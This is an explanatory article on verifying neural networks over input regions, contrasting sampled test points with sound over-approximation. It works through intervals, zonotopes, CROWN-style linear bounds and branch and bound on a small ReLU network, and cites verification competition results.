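# Verifying a neural network on a region: sampled representative points and sound over-approximation

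## What does it mean to verify a network on a whole region?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that the trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The set might contain all images that differ from one photograph by a slight change of brightness, or all flight situations in which an approaching aircraft is still far away. Testing is weaker because it checks the network's answers on only some inputs. The set is usually infinite, so a verifier cannot run the network on every input and has to replace the set with something more manageable. The two main approaches are to pick finitely many inputs and let each one represent the others near it, or to compute a larger, simpler set that provably contains every output the network could produce from the original set.

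Running a network on a few inputs establishes little about its behavior on others. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a tiny network whose weights nobody could interpret at a glance. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9), and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it appears to compute roughly the larger of its two inputs. But on (−100, −100) it returns 0.07, when the larger input is −100.

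### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. A hidden layer (any layer before the last) then applies an activation function to each result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" when it passes a positive number through unchanged and "off" when it replaces a negative number with zero. A classifier has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output.

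The region is the set of inputs for which the property must hold. Most work uses a box around a given input x₀, containing every x whose coordinates are each within some small ε of x₀'s. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) uses handwritten digits of 784 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, and sets ε to 0.1. If pixels can take any real value in that range, the box contains infinitely many images. Storing each pixel in the usual 256 shades of grey still leaves more than 10^1100 images, because every pixel has at least 26 permitted values.

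A network is locally robust if it gives every input in the region around x₀ the same class, even if that class is wrong. For example, a network that classifies a 7 as a 1 throughout the region is locally robust there. Albarghouthi explains that researchers settle for such properties because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, which is also why they train networks to do it.

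To express robustness as a condition on a single number, let f(x) be the score of the class that the network gives x₀, minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust on the region exactly when the minimum of f over the region is positive. Other properties can be expressed with a different f and a threshold t, where verification means showing that the minimum of f over the region exceeds t. An input in the region with f(x) ≤ t is a counterexample. For a collision-avoidance network in which the lowest score wins, for example, Albarghouthi cites the requirement that the score for doing nothing stay below 1,500 whenever a slow intruder is more than 55,947 feet away from a fast aircraft. Verifying this means showing that 1,500 minus the score has a positive minimum over the inputs that describe such situations.

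A verifier is sound if every property it reports as verified is true, and complete if it verifies every true property, given enough time. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that always returns "verified" is complete. Achieving both with a practical amount of computation is hard.

### Why the exact minimum is expensive

Without ReLUs, the problem is easy because the layers collapse into one affine function, f(x) = a·x + c. This function reaches its minimum over a box when each xᵢ is at its lower bound if aᵢ is positive and at its upper bound if aᵢ is negative. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that for networks of this kind, a family of verification questions reduces to linear programs, which are solvable in polynomial time.

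Each ReLU unit has two cases, which Bollig writes as a logical formula: either z ≤ 0 and the unit outputs 0, or z > 0 and the unit outputs z. Combining the formulas for all the units gives a formula in linear real arithmetic, which has a decision procedure, so a sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks is possible in principle. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and no known method avoids this kind of exponential growth on every network. The problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic problems for which decades of work haven't produced one.

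The problem remains hard even for small or simple networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original hardness proof and showed that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identifies the number of ReLU units as the parameter responsible for the hardness. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard. They also show that, under a standard conjecture about how fast logical satisfiability can be solved, the naive method of checking the network's linear pieces one by one is essentially the best possible (a linear piece is a part of the input space on which no unit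 switches between on and off, so the network is affine there). These are worst-case results, and practical verifiers depend on the fact that a particular network on a particular region may be far easier to verify.

Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, available for every network, that no counterexample exists.

### A network small enough to check by hand

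Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate their method on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, one output and no biases:

- First layer: h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)
- Second layer: g₁ = max(0, 4h₁ − 2h₂) and g₂ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂)
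- Output: f = −2g₁ + g₂

The region is the square of inputs within 2 of the point (0, 1) in each coordinate, so x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3.

On this square the lowest output is −33, at the input (2, 1.5). There h₁ = 5.5 and h₂ = 0, so g₁ = 22, g₂ = 11 and f = −44 + 11 = −33. While h₁ is on and h₂ is off, f equals −6h₁, and the output drops as either input grows. Once 4x₂ exceeds 3x₁, h₂ switches on. Near that line each unit of h₂ adds 5 to the output, which is enough to make the output rise with x₂ instead of falling. The lowest point is therefore where the line 4x₂ = 3x₁ meets the right-hand edge of the square, well away from any corner.

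The highest output, calculated by hand, is 132/7, or about 18.86, at the input (6/7, 3). Marzari and colleagues used an exact solver and give the range as −33.0 to 18.89, but the difference doesn't affect any of the properties below. Since f is continuous and the square is in one piece, the network produces every value between its lowest and highest outputs, so the true output set is the whole interval [−33, 18.86].

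The minimum of f on this square is −33, so f stays above −45 and above −40 but not above −30. Someone who doesn't know the minimum has to use a substitute for the region to determine which of these three properties hold.

### Inside the true outputs and outside them

Choosing a finite set of inputs from the region and running the network on them gives a set of outputs that all really occur. It is an under-approximation: it lies inside the true output set and may leave some of it out. Each chosen input is a representative point, run in place of the part of the region around it, and the whole finite set may be called a sampled abstraction of the region. An over-approximation lies on the other side. It contains every output that the network can produce on the region, and possibly others that it can't. In symbols:

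sampled outputs ⊆ true outputs ⊆ over-approximation

A sampled output is one of the network's true outputs, so if it breaks the property, the property is false on the region and the sampled input is a counterexample. If every sampled output satisfies the property, other inputs in the region may still break it. Even for a passing point's nearest neighbours, proving that they pass requires a further fact, such as a limit on how fast the output can change.

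Unlike a set of sampled points, an over-approximation can prove that a property holds on the entire region. It contains every true output, so if all its members satisfy the property, every true output does too. If some member violates the property, the result is inconclusive, because that member may be a real output or one added by the approximation. If the property is in fact true, the failure to prove it is a false alarm.

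The centre and four corners of the square are a natural first choice of sample points. The toy network, for example, outputs 6 at the centre and 2, 18, −18 and −12 at the corners. Marzari and colleagues use over-approximation to obtain a lower bound of −42, replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below.

| Property | Truth | Five samples, lowest output −18 | Over-approximation, lower end −42 |
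|---|---|---|---|
| f > −45 | true | all pass, nothing proved | proved |
| f > −40 | true | all pass, nothing proved | open (a false alarm) |
| f > −30 | false | all pass, nothing proved | open |

The five samples don't distinguish the false property from the true ones. A sixth sample at (2, 1.5) would refute the false property, but the inputs that violate it form a thin triangle against the right-hand edge of the square. The triangle has corners at (2, 1), (2, 12/7) and (20/11, 15/11) and covers about 0.4% of the square's area. The over-approximation fails to prove either the second or the third property, and its result doesn't show that one is true and the other false.

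Together, the two substitutes show that the minimum lies between −42 and −18, the lowest output found so far. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) calls a guarantee "anytime" when a method has both a lower and an upper bound and can keep improving them until they meet.

Marzari and colleagues object that exact verification treats all violations alike, so a region fails whether it contains a single bad input or a large unsafe area. They prefer to bound, with a stated confidence, the fraction of the region that is unsafe. This is a reasonable goal, particularly when failures are rare and no adversary is looking for them. But such a bound does not establish that the minimum of f exceeds t, because a network can satisfy it and still have counterexamples.

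### Abstraction in the sense of abstract interpretation

"Abstraction" has an older and stricter meaning here. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, set out a general theory for analysing a program without running it on every input. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, pictures each possible run of a program as a curve and the errors as a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. Testing checks only some of the curves, so it may miss one that enters the zone. Abstract interpretation draws a shape around all the curves and checks that the shape stays outside the zone.

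The theory uses two translations, abstraction and concretisation. Abstraction turns a set of values into a simple description of it. If the descriptions are intervals, the set {2, 5, 9} becomes "between 2 and 9". Concretisation turns a description into the set of all values that fit it, here every number from 2 to 9. Abstracting a set and then concretising the result may add values, in this case infinitely many, but must never lose any. The same rule applies to each layer of the network. If a value fits the incoming description, the layer's output for that value must fit the outgoing one. When every layer meets this condition, the last description covers every true output, which is what it means for an over-approximation to be sound.

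Cousot points out that some false alarms are unavoidable when verifying programs, because no algorithm can answer every question about what a program will do. For ReLU networks, however, Bollig's translation into logic makes verification decidable. False alarms there result from choosing a faster method, and more computation can in principle remove them.

A finite sample breaks the rule that no value may be lost. If the concretisation of the five inputs above is just those five points, it omits the rest of the square. If we instead stipulate that they stand for the entire square, the five outputs would have to describe everything the network does there. Even widening those outputs to the interval [−18, 18] leaves out the true minimum of −33. A sampled abstraction is therefore not an abstraction in the Cousots' sense. Turning it into one requires assigning each point a neighbourhood, showing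 that the neighbourhoods together cover the region, and proving a bound on what the network can do within each of them.

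## How does over-approximation carry a region through a network?

An over-approximating verifier starts with a simple set that contains the region. Then, layer by layer, it computes a set that contains every output the layer could produce from the previous set. Albarghouthi describes this as executing the network on an infinite set instead of a single input. For each kind of layer, the verifier needs a rule for computing this set without losing any possible output.

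A chain of such rules is sound because containment passes from each layer to the next. Let Xₖ be the set of values that actually occur after layer k, and Sₖ the set the verifier computes for that layer. If Sₖ₋₁ contains all of Xₖ₋₁, every value in Xₖ is the layer's output for some value in Sₖ₋₁, so it is in Sₖ. The starting set S₀ contains the region, and repeating the step carries the containment to the final output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) state the result in this form in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*. Albarghouthi compares such proofs to one Alan Turing published in 1949, which showed that a factorial program was correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and joining the lemmas together.

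Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are all sound, and they differ in which relationships between neurons they can record.

The toy network from the previous section is the example for all three. The values entering the first layer's ReLUs are z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂, and those entering the second layer's are v₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and v₂ = 2h₁ + h₂.

### Intervals

The simplest description gives each neuron a lowest and a highest possible value. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, take the upper end of every term with a positive weight and the lower end of every term with a negative weight. The lowest value comes from the opposite choices. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. On the toy network, with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], the steps are:

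- z₁ lies in [−5, 7] and z₂ in [−10, 18]
- h₁ lies in [0, 7] and h₂ in [0, 18]
- v₁ lies in [0 − 36, 28 − 0] = [−36, 28] and v₂ in [0, 14 + 18] = [0, 32]
- g₁ lies in [0, 28] and g₂ in [0, 32]
- f = −2g₁ + g₂ lies in [−56 + 0, 0 + 32] = [−56, 32]

The true range is about [−33, 18.86], so the network can't reach either end of the computed range [−56, 32]. An output of −56 would require g₁ = 28 and g₂ = 0 on the same input, but g₁ can equal 28 only if h₁ = 7, and then g₂ is at least 14. An output of 32 would require both h₁ = 7, which needs x₁ = 2, and h₂ = 18, which needs x₁ = −2.

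Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it treats neurons as if they varied independently. In fact, they all depend on the same inputs, and each layer combines their values again.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records some of the dependence between neurons' values. It describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each of which can be any number from −1 to 1. A symbol that appears in two neurons' expressions has the same value in both. The resulting set is convex, flat-sided and symmetric about its centre.

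Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, introduced this technique for neural networks, and they illustrate it with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around the points has x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Their zonotope is

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

Suppose the next layer computes 2x₁ − x₂. The box gives the range [−3, 3]. In the zonotope, the centres and half of the ε₁ term cancel, leaving 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies in [−2, 2]. The zonotope's bound is therefore tight enough to prove that 2x₁ − x₂ is at least −2, which is true of all four points, but the box's bound is not.

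General polyhedra, which allow any set of linear inequalities, fit even more closely. For these four points, the box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. But the number of inequalities can grow exponentially as a polyhedron passes through the layers, so polyhedra are not feasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope without adding points, but a ReLU may not. If a unit's input is never negative, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if the input is never positive, the output is zero. A unit is unstable if its input has a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. For an unstable unit, AI2 cuts the zonotope in two at zero, applies the matching ReLU case to each part, and encloses both results in a new zonotope. Both the cut and the enclosure may add points, because half a zonotope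 is usually not a zonotope. AI2 can also delay some of the merging by keeping several zonotopes, up to a fixed number.

In one test, Gehr and colleagues took an image of the digit 8 and allowed 84 of its pixels to brighten independently. The region contained more than 10^1154 images at 64-bit precision, and AI2 proved in a single pass that a convolutional network classified all of them as 8.

Cutting and merging is slow, however. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced it with a formula in their system DeepZ. If an unstable unit's input has the expression x̂, its output becomes

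λx̂ + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

The formula describes a parallelogram around the graph of the ReLU. Its upper edge is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and its lower edge is the parallel line through the origin. A new noise symbol, ε_new, covers the gap between them. Among zonotope rules that change only this unit's expression, this one gives the smallest parallelogram by area. Applying the rule takes time proportional to the number of symbols, but each unstable unit adds another symbol, so the analysis slows down as the region grows.

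For the toy network, the inputs are x₁ = 2ε₁ and x₂ = 1 + 2ε₂. Applying the formula by hand gives expressions for h₁ and h₂ that share both symbols, with opposite signs on ε₁. As a result, the upper bound on v₂ = 2h₁ + h₂ falls from 32 to about 24.3, against a true maximum of 20. The lower bound loosens from 0 to about −4.5 because the parallelogram's lower edge allows negative ReLU outputs. The final output bounds are roughly [−60.6, 52.6], wider than the interval result.

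Zonotopes are not always tighter than intervals, although Gehr and colleagues proved substantially more properties of real networks with zonotopes. A verifier can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each neuron, because the neuron's value must lie in both sets.

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

The parallelogram's weakness is that its lower edge must have the same slope as its upper edge. Linear relaxation drops this requirement and bounds each unstable unit with two lines chosen separately:

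αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for z between l and u

The upper line joins (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line between l and u, and any straight line that dips below it there would be unsound. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, because ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z, and so at least any weighted average of the two. Stable units need no relaxation because ReLU is already linear between their bounds.

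Two groups built verifiers on this idea at about the same time. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Singh, Gehr and colleagues developed a similar method, DeepPoly, from abstract interpretation in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019).

Both methods work backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. To get a lower bound on the output, they replace each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the values entering those units, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's units. The methods substitute those sums, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum of a linear function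 over a box is then easy to find.

The method gives tighter bounds than intervals because it collects terms before bounding them. Singh and colleagues show this on a small network whose two outputs have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. The ranges overlap, so they don't show that the first output is always larger. But the linear expressions are a + b + 1 for the first output and b for the second, where a and b are the outputs of the last hidden layer's two ReLUs. Subtracting the second from the first cancels b and leaves a + 1, which is at least 1 because a ReLU's output is never negative, so the first output is always larger.

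The method needs bounds l and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines. On the toy network, Marzari and colleagues take these from the interval calculation and set α to 0 throughout. The lower bound then takes four steps:

1. Start from f = −2g₁ + g₂. Since v₁ lies in [−36, 28], g₁ is unstable, and its weight is negative, so use the upper line: g₁ ≤ (28/64)(v₁ + 36) = 0.4375v₁ + 15.75. Since v₂ is never negative, g₂ = v₂. Therefore f ≥ −0.875v₁ + v₂ − 31.5.
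2. Substitute v₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and v₂ = 2h₁ + h₂. The result is f ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5.
3. The weight on h₁ is negative, so use h₁ ≤ (7/12)(z₁ + 5). The weight on h₂ is positive, so use h₂ ≥ 0. Therefore f ≥ −0.875z₁ − 35.875.
4. Substitute z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ to get f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875. Over the square, the right-hand side is lowest at (2, 3), where it equals −42.

For the upper bound, we swap the upper and lower lines. Since g₁ ≥ 0, f ≤ v₂ = 2h₁ + h₂. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their upper lines gives about 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26, which reaches 24.3 at (2, 3).

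CROWN therefore encloses the output in [−42, 24.3], compared with [−56, 32] for intervals. The lower bound of −42, used in the previous section, proves f > −45 but not f > −40, while the interval bound of −56 proves neither.

The last step also works for regions that aren't boxes. If the final lower bound is a·x + c and the region is the ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓp norm, the bound's minimum over the region is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a box, distance is the largest coordinate change (p = ∞), so q = 1 and ‖a‖q is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For the toy network this gives −0.875 − 35.875 − 2 × 2.625 = −42 again. Zhang and colleagues reported computing such a bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

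### Choosing the lower line

The tightest convex shape around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and z. DeepPoly keeps only one of the two lower lines because keeping both can make the number of constraints grow very quickly over many layers. It uses the one that leaves the smaller area beneath the upper line, which has slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise.

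A smaller area at one unit does not guarantee a better bound on the output. The toy network's lower bound depends on only one lower line, the one for h₂, where l = −10 and u = 18. The area rule picks slope 1 for this line. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, this lowers the bound on f from −42 to −66, which is worse than the interval bound. The line z₂ is closer to the ReLU over most of the range, but it falls to −10 at one end, and the minimum over the square is near that end.

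The best slope for h₂ is 7/88, or about 0.08, which raises the bound to −40.7. α-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, improving them step by step as in network training. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the proof holds whenever the search stops.

α-CROWN also tunes the slopes used to bound hidden units. By hand, choosing a slope of 7/24 for h₂ while bounding v₁ lowers v₁'s upper bound from 28 to 24.5. This brings g₁'s upper line down, and after choosing the best slope for h₂ in the final calculation, the bound on f becomes −36.75. That is enough to prove f > −40. A property such as f > −35, however, is true and remains unproved.

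### Sigmoid units and attention

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is not exactly linear on any interval, so a verifier has to relax every sigmoid unit whose input varies at all.

Only the lines change in the backward calculation. Zhang and colleagues choose the upper line according to the signs z can take. If z is never positive, the curve bends upwards, so the chord between its two ends lies above it. If z is never negative, the curve bends downwards, and a tangent at any point in the range lies above it. If z can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point further right. For z in [−2, 2], it touches at about z = 0.92. If the touching point would fall beyond u, the chord is a valid upper line. The lower lines follow by symmetry. DeepZ again uses two parallel lines, one through each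 end of the curve. Their slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

A feed-forward layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, an affine step that zonotopes represent exactly. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a sequence, multiplies one input-dependent value by another, first to score how relevant each position is to the others and then to combine the positions' contents in proportion to those scores. A product of two varying quantities is not affine, so these multiplications also need a relaxation.

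Suppose a lies in [lₐ, uₐ] and b in [l_b, u_b]. Then (a − lₐ)(b − l_b) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear lower bound:

ab ≥ l_b·a + lₐ·b − lₐl_b

Starting from (a − lₐ)(u_b − b) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound in the same way:

ab ≤ u_b·a + lₐ·b − lₐu_b

Between its two multiplications, attention applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Exponentials and reciprocals of positive numbers are convex, so on an interval a chord bounds them from above and a tangent from below. The division is then a product of an exponential and a reciprocal, which also has to be relaxed. These approximations build on one another, and each weight depends on every score, so looseness in one score's bounds affects the bounds on every weight.

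The auto_LiRPA library, which underlies α,β-CROWN, and the zonotope-based tool PyRAT both support transformers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to settle the property, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. A smaller part usually gives narrower intervals for the hidden units, and so tighter bounding lines. If the lower bound on a part exceeds the threshold, the property is proved there. Otherwise, the verifier searches that part for a counterexample and splits it again if it finds none. It stops when it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample.

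One way to branch is to cut up the region. Take the toy network and the property f > −40, using the plain CROWN calculation with interval bounds on hidden units and lower lines of slope 0. Cutting the square in half across x₂, and then cutting the upper half again, gives:

| Part of the square | Lower bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ from −1 to 3 (whole square) | −42 | split |
| x₂ from −1 to 1 | −30 | proved |
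| x₂ from 1 to 3 | −42 | split |
| x₂ from 1 to 2 | −36 | proved |
| x₂ from 2 to 3 | −31.1 | proved |

The first cut does not improve the bound on the upper half, because h₁ can still reach 7 there and the lower line still allows h₂ to be 0. After the second cut, z₂ is at least 2 on the top strip, so h₂ is always on and needs no relaxation. On the strip below, h₁ is at most 6. The three parts cover the square, so their bounds prove f > −40 on all of it.

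The same search refutes f > −30. On the part with x₂ from −1 to 1, the linear bound is lowest at (2, 1). The network outputs exactly −30 there, so (2, 1) is a counterexample to the strict inequality. This point is a corner of the violating triangle that the five sample points in the previous section missed.

Cutting the region into parts works well when the network has few inputs, but for a 784-pixel image, halving the range of every pixel once would produce 2^784 parts.

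The alternative is to branch on an unstable ReLU, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In either case the unit is exactly linear. If h₂ is off in the toy network, then h₂ = 0, both second-layer units are on or at zero, and f = −6h₁. With the upper line for h₁, this gives

f ≥ −7x₁ − 3.5x₂ − 17.5

The minimum over the whole square is still −42, at (2, 3). But h₂ is on at (2, 3), so that point isn't part of this case. The split helps only if the calculation uses the condition that defines the case, z₂ ≤ 0.

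β-CROWN, another successor to CROWN, does this by adding βz₂ to the right-hand side, for some β ≥ 0. Since z₂ is never positive in this case, the extra term can only lower the expression, so the inequality remains true. Yet the minimum over the square can go up. With β = 7/8, the x₂ terms cancel and the bound becomes −9.625x₁ − 17.5, whose minimum is −36.75. The verifier can therefore use the split condition and still take its minimum over a plain box.

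When h₂ is on, the corresponding calculation gives a bound of −40.7, which is slightly too weak. Splitting that case on g₁ finishes the proof. If g₁ is off, then f = g₂ ≥ 0, and if g₁ is on, the bound is again −36.75.

Branching on units makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks if it uses the split conditions fully. The network has finitely many units, so enough splits fix every ReLU as on or off. In each resulting case, the network is affine and the inputs form a box cut by linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the exact minimum. In the toy network, the case with h₁ and g₁ on and h₂ off has f = −12x₁ − 6x₂, and the linear program returns the true minimum of −33, at (2, 1.5). If no case has a minimum at or below the threshold, the property is true. Otherwise, the linear program gives a counterexample.

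Splitting n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, the same exponential growth as in the exact methods described earlier. Branch and bound helps when the relaxations settle most cases after a few splits. The toy proof needed three cases out of a possible eight.

A sigmoid unit has no on and off states, so the verifier cannot make it linear by cutting its input range into finitely many pieces. The bounding lines fit more closely on smaller pieces, but some slack always remains, so proving a property that holds by a very small margin may take a great many cuts.

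### The tools that use these methods

Most leading verifiers combine one of these sets with some form of branching. Kaulen and colleagues collected the developers' own descriptions of the tools entered in the 2025 competition, which α,β-CROWN won:

| Tool | What it propagates | How it refines the result |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with tuned slopes | splits the region or the units, and adds cutting planes |
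| NeuralSAT | an abstraction of the network under a partial choice of on and off units | learns from choices that prove impossible |
| PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones |
| CORA | zonotopes, many at a time on a graphics processor | splits inputs and units together, and narrows down the unsafe inputs |
| NNV | star sets | moves from coarse sets to finer ones, and to exact ones where possible |
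| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes and simple linear bounds | moves between several levels of abstraction |

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes some of the points added by the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. α,β-CROWN generates these inequalities during the search. For smaller networks, it can instead pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles the on-or-off choices directly.

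NeuralSAT uses a search method from programs that solve logical formulas. It assigns "on" or "off" to some units and uses an abstraction of the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it identifies the assignments that caused the conflict and records a rule against that combination. The rule can eliminate branches that NeuralSAT has not yet visited.

A star set is a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Cutting a star set at zero for a ReLU therefore gives two star sets and adds no points. NNV and nnenum can compute the exact output set of a ReLU network by keeping the two sets separate, but the number of sets may double with every unstable unit. Both tools therefore try coarser sets first. NNV runs a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries two over-approximations, and uses the exact method only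 if the property is still undecided.

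## How much does over-approximation add to the true set, and what does that cost?

Over-approximation covers the whole region, but the computed set also contains excess outputs, which no input produces. In the toy network, this excess stops the plain CROWN bound of −42 from proving the true property f > −40. The linear expression behind that bound is lowest at the input (2, 3), so this point is the natural candidate for a counterexample. The network returns −12 there, which is 30 above the linear expression and satisfies the property, so the alarm is false.

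### Where the excess comes from

Two units account for the entire excess of 30. At (2, 3) the true value of g₁ is 16, but its upper line gives 22.75. The output multiplies g₁ by −2, so the difference lowers the bound by 13.5. The true value of h₂ is 6, but its lower line gives 0. Its weight at that stage of the calculation is 2.75, so this lowers the bound by another 16.5. The third relaxed unit, h₁, adds nothing to the excess at this input because its upper line touches the ReLU there. Stable units never add any, so the excess tends to grow with the number of unstable units, and therefore with the size of the region.

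Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. The interval calculation puts v₁, the value entering g₁, between −36 and 28, but v₁ never exceeds 22 on the square. With 22 as the upper bound, the verifier could draw a lower line above g₁, and the same calculation would give about −34.6 instead of −42. Most of the distance between −42 and the true minimum of −33 therefore comes from the loose upper bound on v₁. In a deep network, the verifier draws each layer's lines using bounds that were already widened in earlier layers.

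The remaining cause is lost dependence between quantities. Interval bounds keep none of this dependence, so they include combinations of g₁ and g₂ that no input produces. Linear bounds keep each unit's dependence on the inputs, but they still allow for the worst error of each relaxation separately. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses the effect of this on small regions. For methods that relax one operation at a time, the second-order part of the bound is a sum of separate maxima, one per operation, while the exact term is a single maximum over all of them together. Different operations usually reach their maxima at different inputs, so the sum is too large.

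Over-approximation is a serious problem for properties that compare two runs of a network. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ of each other. If a verifier bounds the two runs separately, it can only bound the difference between their outputs by the full width of the output range, however close the inputs are. Verifiers for such properties instead track the difference between each unit's values in the two runs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, also split cases on the sign of that difference, and they settled more problems than methods that split on single units.

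### How to measure it

On a network small enough to solve exactly, the computed range can be compared with the true one, which for the toy network is about 51.9 wide:

| Method | Computed range | Width relative to the true range | Distance below the true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−56, 32] | 1.70 | 23 |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | [−60.6, 52.6] | 2.18 | 27.6 |
| CROWN, lower slopes of 0 | [−42, 24.3] | 1.28 | 9 |

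Width is only a rough guide to whether a proof will succeed. Proving a property such as f > −40 depends only on the lower bound, and an excess of 9 doesn't prevent the proof if the threshold is −50 instead.

For larger networks the true range is usually unknown, so researchers instead find upper and lower limits on the share of test inputs that are robust. For the upper limit, they attack each input, typically with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in small steps that worsen the network's answer and moves the input back whenever it leaves the region. The share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack is the upper limit. The lower limit is the share that a verifier proves robust, called certified accuracy. The gap between the limits combines the verifier's false alarms with the counterexamples that the attack missed, and the limits alone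 don't show how much each contributes.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by constructing problems whose answer is known. Its problems include attention layers built so that the highest-scoring position in each row stays the same throughout the region, with a proved limit on how far the layer's output can move. If the classifier's margin is large enough, the network is certainly robust, and any failure to prove it is a false alarm or a timeout.

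The annual verification competition offers another way to count false alarms. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if none of these settles the problem. On several benchmarks the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled every instance, so the number of true properties is known:

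| Benchmark | True properties | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 |
| Digit classifier under shearing | 64 | 53 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 418 | 161 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 14 |

Timeouts may explain some of the failures, but probably not those on safeNLP, where the networks have a single hidden layer of 128 units. With one hidden layer and a box as the region, the bounds on every unit's input are exact. Relaxing the units one by one was apparently enough by itself to leave more than half of the true properties unproved.

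### Limits that better slopes can't remove

Tuning the slopes raises the toy network's lower bound to at most −36.75. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly, with the full triangle around every unstable unit, gives the same bound, so no method that relaxes each unit separately can prove the true property f > −35 without splitting the problem.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same thing happens on real networks. They put existing verifiers of this kind into one framework and computed the best bound it allows. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered ReLU networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), some trained normally and some trained to be robust. The best bound did little to close the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what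 PGD could break.

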